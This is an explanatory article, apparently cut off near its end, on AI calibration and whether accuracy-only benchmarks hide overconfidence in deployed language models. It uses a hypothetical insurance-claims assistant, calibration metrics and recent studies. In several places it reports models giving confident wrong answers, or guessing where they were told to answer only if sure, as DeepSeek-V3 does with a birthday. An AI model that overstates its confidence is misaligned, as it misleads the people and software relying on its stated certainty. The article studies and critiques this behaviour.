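# Can accuracy tests miss overconfidence that builds up when aligned AI models are deployed?

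## What calibration and overconfidence are, and what the claim says

A language model can attach a probability to each of its answers, and software can use that probability to decide what to do next. The model is overconfident when those probabilities are higher than the share of its answers that are correct. Some researchers worry that even slight overconfidence in models trained to be helpful and safe can do growing damage over many decisions, while tests that count only right and wrong answers show no problem.

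Suppose an insurer uses an AI assistant to read insurance claims, judge whether each one is valid, and state how sure it is. When the assistant states 95% confidence that a claim is valid, it approves the claim automatically. Anything less goes to a member of staff. In the 95% band, the assistant is right 92% of the time. That may well be good accuracy, but the insurer chose the threshold expecting one bad approval in twenty, and it is getting one in twelve or thirteen.

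### Measuring the gap

Calibration is agreement between confidence and results. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the standard example that out of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. A model is perfectly calibrated if P(right | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1. Calibration is a property of a set of answers and is separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model that always gives 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, though nobody can tell from its confidence which answers are wrong.

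Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 claims and only ever states one of two confidence levels (the figures are invented):

| Stated confidence | Claims | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 552 | 92% | +3 points |
| 70% | 400 | 298 | 74.5% | −4.5 points |
| All (mean 85%) | 1,000 | 850 | 85% | 0 |

A model is overconfident when its mean confidence exceeds its accuracy on the same answers, and the difference is called the confidence gap. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) used this definition in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study of eleven models. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, a gap of nine points. The gap depends on which answers are averaged. The assistant's gap is three points in the 95% band, where it acts alone, but zero over all its claims, because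 it is underconfident about the claims it passes to staff. The insurer cares about the 95% band because the assistant pays those claims without anyone checking them.

The expected calibration error (ECE) stops gaps of opposite sign from cancelling. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the distance between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weights each distance by the bin's share of the answers:

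ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

For the assistant, this gives 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.045 = 0.036, or 3.6%. The absolute value discards the direction of the error, so Michael and colleagues reported overconfidence separately. The result also depends on where the analyst draws the bins. A useless model can also score perfectly. If the assistant stated 85% on every claim, its ECE would be zero, but it would never approve anything.

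A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. The assistant's 95% band is just below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence, and its 70% band is above it. Guo and colleagues note that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may be based on only a few.

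The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a model that assigns 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.25. At 95% confidence, a right approval scores (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 and a wrong one scores 0.9025. The assistant's average over the whole band is 0.0745. If it had stated its actual accuracy of 92%, the average would have been 0.0736, which is lower by 0.0009, the square of the three-point gap between confidence and accuracy. Only truthful probabilities minimise the Brier score, but a gap of this size barely changes it.

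AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The assistant scores about 0.66. Its score would stay the same if it took ten points off every confidence it stated, because AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence.

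Poor calibration and poor discrimination need different fixes. An insurer that knows answers marked "95%" are right 92% of the time can relabel them or change its confidence threshold. Such adjustments can't separate right answers from wrong ones when both carry the same confidence. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found roughly this pattern when GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated their own success on 100 hard programming tasks. For failed tasks, 62% of the estimates were 0.7 or higher, and the confidence levels for successes and failures overlapped almost completely.

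A three-point gap is small compared with many that researchers have measured. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) reports that leading models answered a set of chemistry questions with mean confidence of 0.99 to 1.00 but accuracy between 56% and 72%. In the same test, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 83.8% of the time at a mean confidence of 0.838. Its overall gap was zero even though its ECE was 2.7%, because errors in different bins cancelled in the average, as they did for the assistant.

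The real systems most like the claims assistant are those in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026). They pick an agent's next action from a supplied list and return a probability for each option, which the surrounding software can use to decide whether to proceed. The researchers asked one system, JEV, a second time, with extra information, only when its confidence fell below 0.7. On tasks with explicit rules, this reached 93.2% accuracy with a second request in 38% of cases. The same threshold would hardly ever trigger for Gemma-4-31B, whose mean confidence was 0.98 and accuracy 79%. Calibration varied far more between systems than accuracy did, with an ECE of 2.6% for Cygnet and 26.6% for Vega-27B. Unlike Gemma-4-31B, Vega-27B was underconfident, with a mean confidence of 0.51 and an accuracy of 78%.

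### Where the confidence is read

All these measures need a confidence number as input. That number can come from at least three sources, which can give different numbers for the same answer.

One measure of a model's confidence is its token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each a probability given the text so far. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the answer has a probability of 0.68. Analysts often use the geometric mean instead, here 0.88, so that long answers don't score lower just because they are long. Another measure is stated confidence, where the prompt asks the model how sure it is and it writes, for example, "95%". The last is behaviour. A model may hedge, express doubt or decline to answer, and people use these signals to judge its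 confidence even when it gives no number.

Token probabilities measure how likely a wording is at a given point in a text, not whether the answer is true. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, but a model splits the probability between them. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this problem by showing a model its own proposed answer, asking whether it was true or false, and reading the probability of "true".

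The text before an answer also affects how confident a model appears. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer and the model's stated confidence in it fixed, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token probability. Across five models and four question sets, the mean token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations with the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt. In eight combinations, the change also reversed whether token probability or stated confidence looked better calibrated. Anyone who reports that a model is overconfident therefore has to specify which signal they used and how they measured it.

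For the insurer, the choice is already made because its software reads the stated number. If the assistant writes that an invoice date looks odd but then states 95% confidence, the claim goes through.

### How developers train these models

Developers build these models in stages, and the dispute is partly about which stage causes the overconfidence. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. This produces a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a Llama base model is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the calendar for 2009. Instruction tuning trains the base model on questions paired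 with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model is trained to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the second model with a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes the three later stages as teaching form, taste and judgment.

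Here, "aligned" means only that a model has been trained to follow instructions and human preferences. An aligned model is not necessarily well calibrated. Models without alignment training can also be overconfident, as Guo and colleagues found with image classifiers in 2017.

### What the claim says

The accumulation claim is that alignment training leaves a model with a small, systematic confidence gap, that the harm from that gap accumulates as the model makes more decisions, and that accuracy-only evaluation fails to show it. Such evaluation records the share of right answers and ignores confidence and abstention. Most of the ambiguity is in the word "accumulates", which people use for three different processes.

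In the simplest case, called static miscalibration, the gap stays constant while the losses add up. The assistant is overconfident by three percentage points on its first day and still is two years later. Every thousand approvals it makes alone include about thirty more bad ones than its stated confidence implied, so the total loss grows with volume even though the model gets no worse. Whether the insurer is misled depends on whether it believed the stated confidence. If it had measured the actual 92% and set its threshold and reserves accordingly, it would still pay for the same bad approvals, but it would not have been misled about them.

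A gap can also compound along a chain of steps. Suppose the assistant handles a claim in ten steps, each building on the one before, such as reading the documents, matching them to a policy and checking for duplicates. If the steps fail independently, 95% reliability at each gives a 60% chance that everything goes right, and 92% gives 43%. In real chains, an agent's errors depend on what it did earlier, so good calibration at every step does not guarantee good calibration for the whole run, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows. In the paper's runs of up to 50 steps, averaging over all stages could hide overconfidence that appeared only late. This compounding happens within a single run. It doesn't require the model to change from month to month, and it doesn't make later ten-step claims riskier than earlier ones.

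Calibration drift, the last and most alarming sense, is a widening of the gap over time. This can happen even if the model stays the same, because the claims it handles can change. Michael and colleagues found that overconfidence grows with difficulty. On their hardest life-expectancy questions, where a guess had to fall within a year of the age at death, models put their chance of being right at 34.2% when the true chance was 9.6%. In a season of unusual storm damage, the assistant could still state 95% confidence while its accuracy falls to 88%. The model may also change. When Li and colleagues reran JEV, which its vendor hosts, after five days, its decisions matched the earlier ones in 96.3% of cases.

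Confidence can also shift within a single conversation, as a model builds on its own earlier answers. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, tested for this and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 became slightly less confident, while Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change. A conversation is much shorter than the months of use in the accumulation claim, and Claude's confidence fell, whereas the claim requires it to rise.

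The term "accuracy tests" also covers two kinds of measurement. Before release, a developer runs a benchmark on a fixed set of questions. After release, accuracy can be measured on live traffic. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) distinguish controlled evaluation before release from measurement after a system goes into use, and they list tracking drift among the purposes of the latter. A benchmark that records confidence can reveal static miscalibration if its questions resemble the real ones, but it can't reveal drift that hasn't happened yet. Measuring accuracy on live traffic can detect the drift in the storm season example, as long as somebody finds out which approvals were wrong.

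Even live accuracy can miss growing overconfidence. Suppose the assistant starts stating 95% on half the claims it used to mark 70%, without changing its judgments. It is still right on 850 claims in 1,000, so its overall accuracy is unchanged. But it now approves 800 claims alone instead of 600, and if the relabelled claims are typical of their old band, the number of bad approvals among those it approves alone rises from 48 to 99. The insurer would notice this by tracking accuracy within the 95% band instead of overall accuracy.

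Those who take the accumulation claim seriously, including Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, argue that training improves what developers measure, and that developers mostly do not measure calibration. They expect that as software acts on more answers that no person reads, confident errors will pass into later steps with nothing to identify them as mistakes.

Sceptics reply that a steady three-point gap is an ordinary measurement problem, which the insurer can find by comparing stated confidence with outcomes and fix by moving its threshold. They can add that the gap can reverse depending on the task, since Michael and colleagues found underconfidence on easy tests, so there is no general reason to expect the errors to accumulate in one direction.

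## The case that accuracy scores hide overconfidence

An insurer can correct a steady confidence gap, but only if someone compares stated confidence with outcomes. People who worry about hidden overconfidence say the usual tests give no one a reason to make that comparison. Developers compete on accuracy, which doesn't measure confidence. Some researchers go further and argue that this competition rewards models that guess.

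### Why accuracy can't register confidence

A model facing a multiple-choice question gives each option a score. Suppose there are three options, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The software turns these into probabilities by dividing each score by a number called the temperature, T, and comparing the exponentials:

P(option) = e^(its score ÷ T) ÷ (sum of e^(score ÷ T) over all options)

At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the top option gets 7.39 ÷ 11.11, or 67%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the scores to 4, 2 and 0, and the top option gets 87%. Raising it to 2 changes them to 1, 0.5 and 0, and the top option gets 51%. The same option comes first every time because dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

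Suppose a long test consists of such questions, and the top option is right 67% of the time, the second 24% and the third 9%.

| Temperature | Confidence in the top option | Accuracy if the software takes the top option | Accuracy if it draws an option at random by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 67% | 43% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 67% | 61% |

The model is well calibrated at a temperature of 1, underconfident by 16 points at 2 and overconfident by 20 points at 0.5. Accuracy is 67% in every row as long as the software takes the top option. If an insurer let the software act alone above 80% confidence, it would act on all of these answers at a temperature of 0.5 and none of them at 1, but the test score would be the same. In 2017, Guo and colleagues corrected overconfident image classifiers by choosing a better temperature, which left every prediction unchanged.

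AUROC may not reveal the change either. When each question has two options, confidence in the top one rises with the gap between their scores at any temperature. Changing the temperature therefore doesn't change how the questions rank by confidence, so AUROC stays the same. With three or more options, the ranking can change.

The argument no longer holds when a model samples its answers, as the last column of the table shows. Chat systems often do this, drawing each token at random according to its probability instead of always taking the likeliest. Temperature then affects which answers the model gives, and so changes accuracy. In this example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises accuracy from 51% to 61%, which a developer would read as good news. But the model's mean confidence in the options it draws is then 77%, 16 points above its accuracy. In a long answer, sampling also changes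 the reasoning before the final choice, so accuracy could rise or fall.

Rescaling applies to token probabilities, but a model can also state its confidence in its response. A grader who checks only the answer ignores that statement, so a model that wrote "99% sure" after every answer instead of "60% sure" would have the same accuracy.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense show the practical consequence by comparing two models that are each right 90% of the time. One is less confident when it is wrong, which warns users of possible mistakes, while the other is just as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. Using confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones is a matter of discrimination as much as calibration, and accuracy measures neither. Nobody disputes this logic, but it doesn't establish whether real models with similar accuracy differ much in their confidence.

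### Real models with the same accuracy

Accuracy scores hide overconfidence on one prominent test, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that the data company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety put together to be hard for leading models. On the leaderboard of Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, as of November 2026, one model has an accuracy of 46.50% and a calibration error of 20. The model directly below it has an accuracy of 46.44%, a difference of one or two questions, but a calibration error of 51. Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*, which lists Scale's figures from May 2026, identifies the lower model as Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

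Scale Labs asks each model for an answer and a confidence level, then uses another model to check the answer against the official one. Where possible, it sets the temperature to 0, so the model in effect always picks the most likely token and sampling randomness has little effect on the results. It measures calibration error as a root mean square, which gives large gaps between confidence and accuracy more weight than the ECE does. A model that claimed 100% confidence on every question and got 46.44% right would score about 54. Gemini's score of 51 is close to that, which suggests it was nearly certain of most of its answers, right or wrong.

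Scale Labs ranks models by accuracy alone. It counts one model as better than another only when their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, so five models tie for second place, with accuracies from 44.32% to 46.50%. Four of them have reported calibration errors of 20, 38 (OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro), 51 and 51. The fifth, Sonnet 5.5, is a new entry with no calibration figure.

Scale Labs openly prints the calibration error next to the accuracy and calls it an important metric, but the error doesn't affect the ranking and is easily left out of summaries. In an October 2026 overview of its leaderboards, Scale Labs gave only scores and their intervals, including for HLE-Diamond, a newer version of the exam.

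The exam probably exaggerates how overconfident these models are in ordinary work. It included only questions that several leading models of the time had got wrong, so it contains many that models answer incorrectly but confidently. Also, according to Wikipedia, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up 18% of the exam, so this would affect about 5% of all questions at most. Neither problem can easily explain a 31-point difference between two models that answered the same questions. But a model's calibration error of 51 on this exam can't be used to predict how overconfident it would be when handling insurance claims.

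Across the whole leaderboard, less accurate models tend to be worse calibrated. Models with accuracy below 10% have calibration errors of 69 or more, while those above 40% have errors between 20 and 51. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that is right 5% of the time can be overconfident by up to 95 points, and one that is right half the time by only 50. Accuracy is a fair guide to which models are the worst calibrated, but not to calibration among the models near the top, which are the ones a customer is likely to be choosing between.

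The decision models that Li and colleagues compared are closer to the claims assistant, and the differences between them are just as large. Gemma-4-31B and Vega-27B were within a point of each other in accuracy, but their mean confidence differed by 47 points. Gemma-4-31B was also the most accurate of the seventeen fast systems on the main set of tasks, so a customer who chose by accuracy would have picked one of the worst calibrated.

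One pair of systems in the study comes close to showing the rescaling argument in practice. Decider-chat-31B uses Gemma-4-31B with its weights unchanged but reads the probabilities out by a different method. Its mean confidence was about 0.66, against 0.98 for Gemma read in the ordinary way. Its accuracy on the main set was also lower, at 72% against 81%, and the pair isn't a clean test because Decider-chat-31B also cuts long inputs short. Even so, most of Gemma's 0.98 confidence seems to come from how the software reads the model rather than from what the model can do.

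Li and colleagues found that calibration varied far more than accuracy, which is true if variation is measured as a ratio. Among the fourteen fast systems that they treat as competent, the highest accuracy was about 1.4 times the lowest, while the highest expected calibration error (ECE) was ten times the lowest. But accuracy and ECE each spanned about 24 percentage points.

Their results are better evidence that accuracy hides miscalibration than that it hides overconfidence. Besides Vega-27B, they describe five systems as underconfident: Clef, Kev-9B, OpenAI Decisions, Eikos-27B and Decider-chat-31B. Gemma-4-31B is the only one they single out as overconfident. An insurer that bought one of the underconfident systems would waste staff time on good claims, and it could not have predicted that from the accuracy score either.

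### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Accuracy scores ignore confidence, but researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech make a stronger complaint. They argue that scoring models on accuracy encourages hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) sets out to explain hallucinations, and a later version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Both papers call for changes to how existing benchmarks score answers.

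The argument starts with pretraining, where some of the facts a model encounters follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. If a birthday appears only once in the training text, the model has little to distinguish it from 364 plausible alternatives. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the resulting errors. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This can happen even if the model isn't overconfident. They subtract a term for miscalibration from the bound, so the guaranteed error rate is highest for a well-calibrated base model.

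Later training could deal with such errors by teaching the model to say "I don't know", but ordinary grading favors guessing. A right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article that accompanied the preprint, gives the example of guessing someone's birthday. A random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so over a thousand such questions a model that guesses would score, on average, two or three points more than one that abstains.

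Kalai and colleagues make the same point with two imaginary models with the same knowledge. One signals its uncertainty and never hallucinates. The other always guesses when it is unsure, and it scores higher. DeepSeek-V3 guessed in this way when they asked it for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same criticism of right-or-wrong grading, and adds that human raters often prefer confident answers, which RLHF then rewards.

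Strictly speaking, this argument is about abstaining, and it needs a further step to reach overconfidence. Right-or-wrong grading penalises only one expression of doubt, which is refusing to answer. A model could guess a date, add that it was 1% sure, and lose no marks, so the grading gives it no reason either to inflate that number or to keep it accurate. But an unhedged guess looks the same as knowledge to a reader, and in this sense the scoring encourages models to sound surer than they should.

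OpenAI gives an example from two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column can be calculated from the others.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, as a share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |

The older o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini. Out of every hundred questions, it answered 51 more, getting 2 more right and 49 more wrong. The two models differ in other ways besides their willingness to abstain, so this isn't a controlled experiment. The table also doesn't report confidence, and some of the wrong answers may have been hedged. But the comparison does show that a large difference in behaviour can have little effect on the accuracy score.

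### Making wrong answers cost something

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer loses k points, then answering scores on average

p − k(1 − p)

and abstaining still scores 0. Answering is worthwhile when p is greater than k(1 − p), which is the same as saying that p ÷ (1 − p) is greater than k. An examiner who wants the model to answer only when its confidence is above some threshold t should therefore set

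k = t ÷ (1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75%, 9 for 90% and 19 for 95%. Ordinary grading has no penalty, so its threshold is zero.

The formula also shows how much a small shortfall in accuracy matters. If the insurer's 95% threshold for automating approvals is its break-even point, one bad approval cancels out nineteen good ones. Approvals that were right 95% of the time would score 0.95 − 19 × 0.05 = 0. The claims assistant is right on 92% of them, so it scores 0.92 − 19 × 0.08 = −0.60 per approval. On an accuracy test, the same shortfall is only three percentage points.

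With a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini would have scored −4 per hundred SimpleQA questions and o4-mini −51, so both would have done better by refusing every question. The two models tie at a penalty of about 0.04 points, and any larger penalty reverses their accuracy ranking. That penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of 4%, so anyone who thinks a model should be at least 5% sure before it answers would prefer gpt-5-thinking-mini. Scoring old answers this way is a little unfair, though, because nobody had told either model that it would lose points for mistakes.

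The "open-rubric" evaluation that Kalai and colleagues propose in the *Nature* paper avoids this by telling the model whether and how wrong answers will be penalized. The instructions might say that a right answer scores 1, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" scores 0, so the model can work out that it should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Asking the same questions under different penalties shows whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises. The paper's accompanying code, *Reproducing the experiments*, tests four leading models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions under different instructions about abstaining.

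Overconfidence loses points under such a rubric, but only when the threshold for answering falls between the model's real accuracy and its confidence. Suppose a model is 80% confident on a group of questions and right on 60% of them. With a penalty of 3, it answers and loses an average of 0.6 points per question (0.6 − 3 × 0.4). With a penalty of 1 it answers and gains points, and with a penalty of 9 it abstains. Both decisions are right even though its confidence is wrong, so neither penalty reveals the error. An examiner looking for a gap of three percentage points therefore needs a penalty whose threshold happens to fall inside it. A reliability diagram would find the same gap more directly, provided the model states its confidence, but the open rubric has the advantage of producing a single score for leaderboard rankings.

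OpenAI acknowledges that negative marking is an old idea, long used in some exams. Kalai and colleagues want to add it to the popular benchmarks themselves, rather than rely on separate hallucination tests, which already exist but rarely appear on leaderboards. OpenAI argues that one good hallucination test has little effect when hundreds of other tests reward guessing. It adds that good calibration takes much less computation than high accuracy. For example, a small model with no ability in Māori can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas a model with some ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. If OpenAI is right, developers can fix overconfidence without waiting for more capable models.

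How strongly the incentive affects developers is less clear. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it scored slightly below an older model on SimpleQA, and under the company's public guidelines for model behaviour, admitting uncertainty is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. But the blog Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, from April 2026, set an accuracy record of 57% on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and was confidently wrong nearly nine times out of ten when it went beyond what it knew. Two releases from one company aren't enough to establish how strong the effect is, and neither shows what the developers were aiming for.

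### What developers publish

Much of this would matter less if developers published calibration alongside accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public technical reports and model cards for recent releases in nine model families: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. These documents all include results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks but no calibration results. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 report included calibration and described how RLHF had affected it, but later releases did not continue the practice.

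Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense offer this as an illustration, not a full survey, and allow that they may have missed isolated cases. Their list also leaves out the GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable models, which came out later in 2026, so it can't show what the newest cards contain. Two cards outside the list give mixed evidence. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a digest of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 56.8% on the exam of that name without tools and 64.7% with them. Both figures measure accuracy, although the exam's makers also ask for confidence. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reports more than accuracy, since it is the source of the SimpleQA figures for abstentions and wrong answers. From those figures, a customer can learn how often a model answers when it shouldn't, but not whether it is right 95% of the time when it says it is "95% sure".

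The review doesn't rule out that a developer measures calibration without publishing it. But unpublished measurements don't help the insurer if it has to choose a model and a threshold from the published numbers.

Measuring calibration seems to take little extra work. A calibration score requires only a confidence and a mark of right or wrong for each answer, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say that most current benchmarks already provide both. They make an exception for free-form writing, where many answers can be acceptable and researchers haven't agreed on what "correct" or "confident" should mean. For other tasks, they blame convention for the lack of calibration scores. Machine translation researchers, for instance, already have software that estimates translation quality without a reference text. Its scores would serve as a confidence signal, but researchers rarely report them as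 a property of the translation model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want a calibration column on every major leaderboard, and they want reviewers to object to a paper that omits calibration as they would to one that omits basic training settings.

They also worry that unmeasured overconfidence gets into the research process. Developers now use language models to grade other models and to write training data. A miscalibrated grader biases the rankings and reported improvements that depend on it, and a miscalibrated model that writes training data produces confident mistakes that the next model learns from. Overconfidence could then pass from one generation of models to the next while each generation's accuracy scores look fine. This mechanism is plausible, but theirs is a position paper with no experiments of its own and no estimate of how large the effect is.

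## The case that the danger is overstated

Nobody seems to have set out the opposing case as a single argument. It draws on separate findings by psychologists, calibration researchers, builders of routing software and a testing firm. Most of them were working on other questions and might not call themselves sceptics. There is a counterargument to each finding.

### The limit on the gap

Confidence can't go above 100%, so a model's mean confidence can't exceed its accuracy by more than its error rate:

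confidence gap ≤ 100% − accuracy

A model that is right 99% of the time can be overconfident by at most one percentage point, and a model that is always right cannot be overconfident at all. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) made this point about people answering general-knowledge questions. As models become more accurate, the room for overconfidence therefore shrinks, even if nobody trains them for calibration. In the study by Michael and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 98.8% of reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam. It could have been overconfident by at most 1.2 points, but it was underconfident by six.

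But the limit applies to an average over all answers, and overconfidence can be larger on the harder ones. Suppose the claims assistant improves until it is right on 990 claims in 1,000, including all 950 routine claims but only 40 of the 50 unusual ones. If it states 100% confidence every time, it is overconfident by one percentage point overall and by 20 points on the unusual claims.

Even a gap of less than one percentage point can cause large losses. A model that states 99.9% confidence and is right 99% of the time makes ten times as many mistakes as its confidence implies. An insurer that had set aside money for one bad approval in a thousand would have to pay for ten. The limit on the gap is reassuring when mistakes do little harm, but much less so when one mistake wipes out the gains from hundreds of good decisions.

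### Hard questions and easy questions

The nine-point average gap that Michael and colleagues found combines very different results. A simple average over the eleven models gives these figures for the six sets of questions (the gaps come from unrounded numbers):

| Question set | Task | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 82% | 94% | −12 |
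| SciQ | Multiple-choice science questions | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| HaluEval | Judging a supplied answer, true in 52% of cases | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam | 84% | 59% | +25 |

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect.

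Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. The model is given a person's sex and current age, predicts their age at death, and gives the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables supply the real probability. With a 20-year margin, the models were underconfident, giving an average probability of 80.5% when the real figure was 92.0%. With a one-year margin, they were overconfident by about 25 percentage points.

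The simplest explanation for overconfidence on hard benchmarks is regression to the mean. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does. Suppose a model's confidence and accuracy both average 75%, and its confidence moves by only half as much as its accuracy. It states 85% confidence on a set of questions it gets right 95% of the time, and 65% on a set it gets right 55% of the time. It is underconfident by ten points on the first set and overconfident by ten on the second, with no general tendency either way. A sceptic can therefore argue that a large gap between confidence and accuracy on a hard benchmark reflects the difficulty of the questions as much as any general overconfidence in the model.

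Some of the hard-easy effect may not be real. Merkle showed in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* that it appears whenever mean confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does, and that nearly every judge meets this condition, including a perfect one. Someone who correctly gives themselves a 70% chance on every question might, by luck, get 16 out of 20 on one test and 12 out of 20 on another. They would look underconfident by ten points on the "easy" test and overconfident by ten on the "hard" one. Juslin and colleagues reviewed studies of people choosing between two answers and found that the effect nearly vanished once they corrected for this kind of chance error and for the limits of the confidence scale.

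Luck can't explain much of what Michael and colleagues found, though. It matters in a test of 20 questions, but BoolQ had about 2,500, enough to estimate each model's accuracy to within a percentage point or two. LifeEval takes its probabilities from life tables, so it doesn't depend on observed outcomes. The rest of the effect is confidence that responds too weakly to difficulty, which Juslin and colleagues regarded as more genuine.

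Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were better calibrated than ordinary chat models. On LifeEval, the five reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence and 54.2% accuracy, while the six chat models averaged 66.5% and 52.8%. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models. Some of this advantage may come from memory, since DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly used specific values from the life tables in about 71% of their responses. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in only one of 751 responses, and its expected calibration error was still just 4%.

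There were bad exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4, also a reasoning model, had an average confidence of 96% in the HaluEval answers, but barely half were true. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was 81% confident on the logic puzzles and got 42% right. All eleven models date from 2024 and 2025, so the gap between confidence and accuracy may be different in current models.

The hard-easy effect is a good reason to doubt that overconfidence is the same everywhere. It is less reassuring for users with hard problems, who can't always identify those problems by asking the model. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes an experiment in which models took a graduate economics exam with and without a red herring in the problems. The models recognised the hardest problems as hard, but their difficulty ratings for the rest had little relation to how often they succeeded. The red herring did the most damage on problems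 they had rated easy.

### Comparing models with different accuracy

Another objection is that ranking models by calibration error partly measures accuracy a second time, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*. Suppose two models state 90% confidence on every question, and one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%. Their expected calibration errors (ECEs) are 10% and 30%, although they express confidence in the same way. In the real models that Yang and colleagues studied, the further one model was ahead of another in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be by comparison (a correlation of −0.67).

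Their framework, ACE (Accuracy-Controlled Evaluation), compares two models in three ways that try to remove this advantage:

- Instance-aligned comparison keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. In a typical comparison this was 78% of the questions.
- Distribution-aligned comparison keeps every answer but reweights those of the more accurate model. To bring a model down from 80% accuracy to 60%, each right answer counts 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75 times and each wrong one 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2 times. In the example above, both models then have an ECE of 30%.
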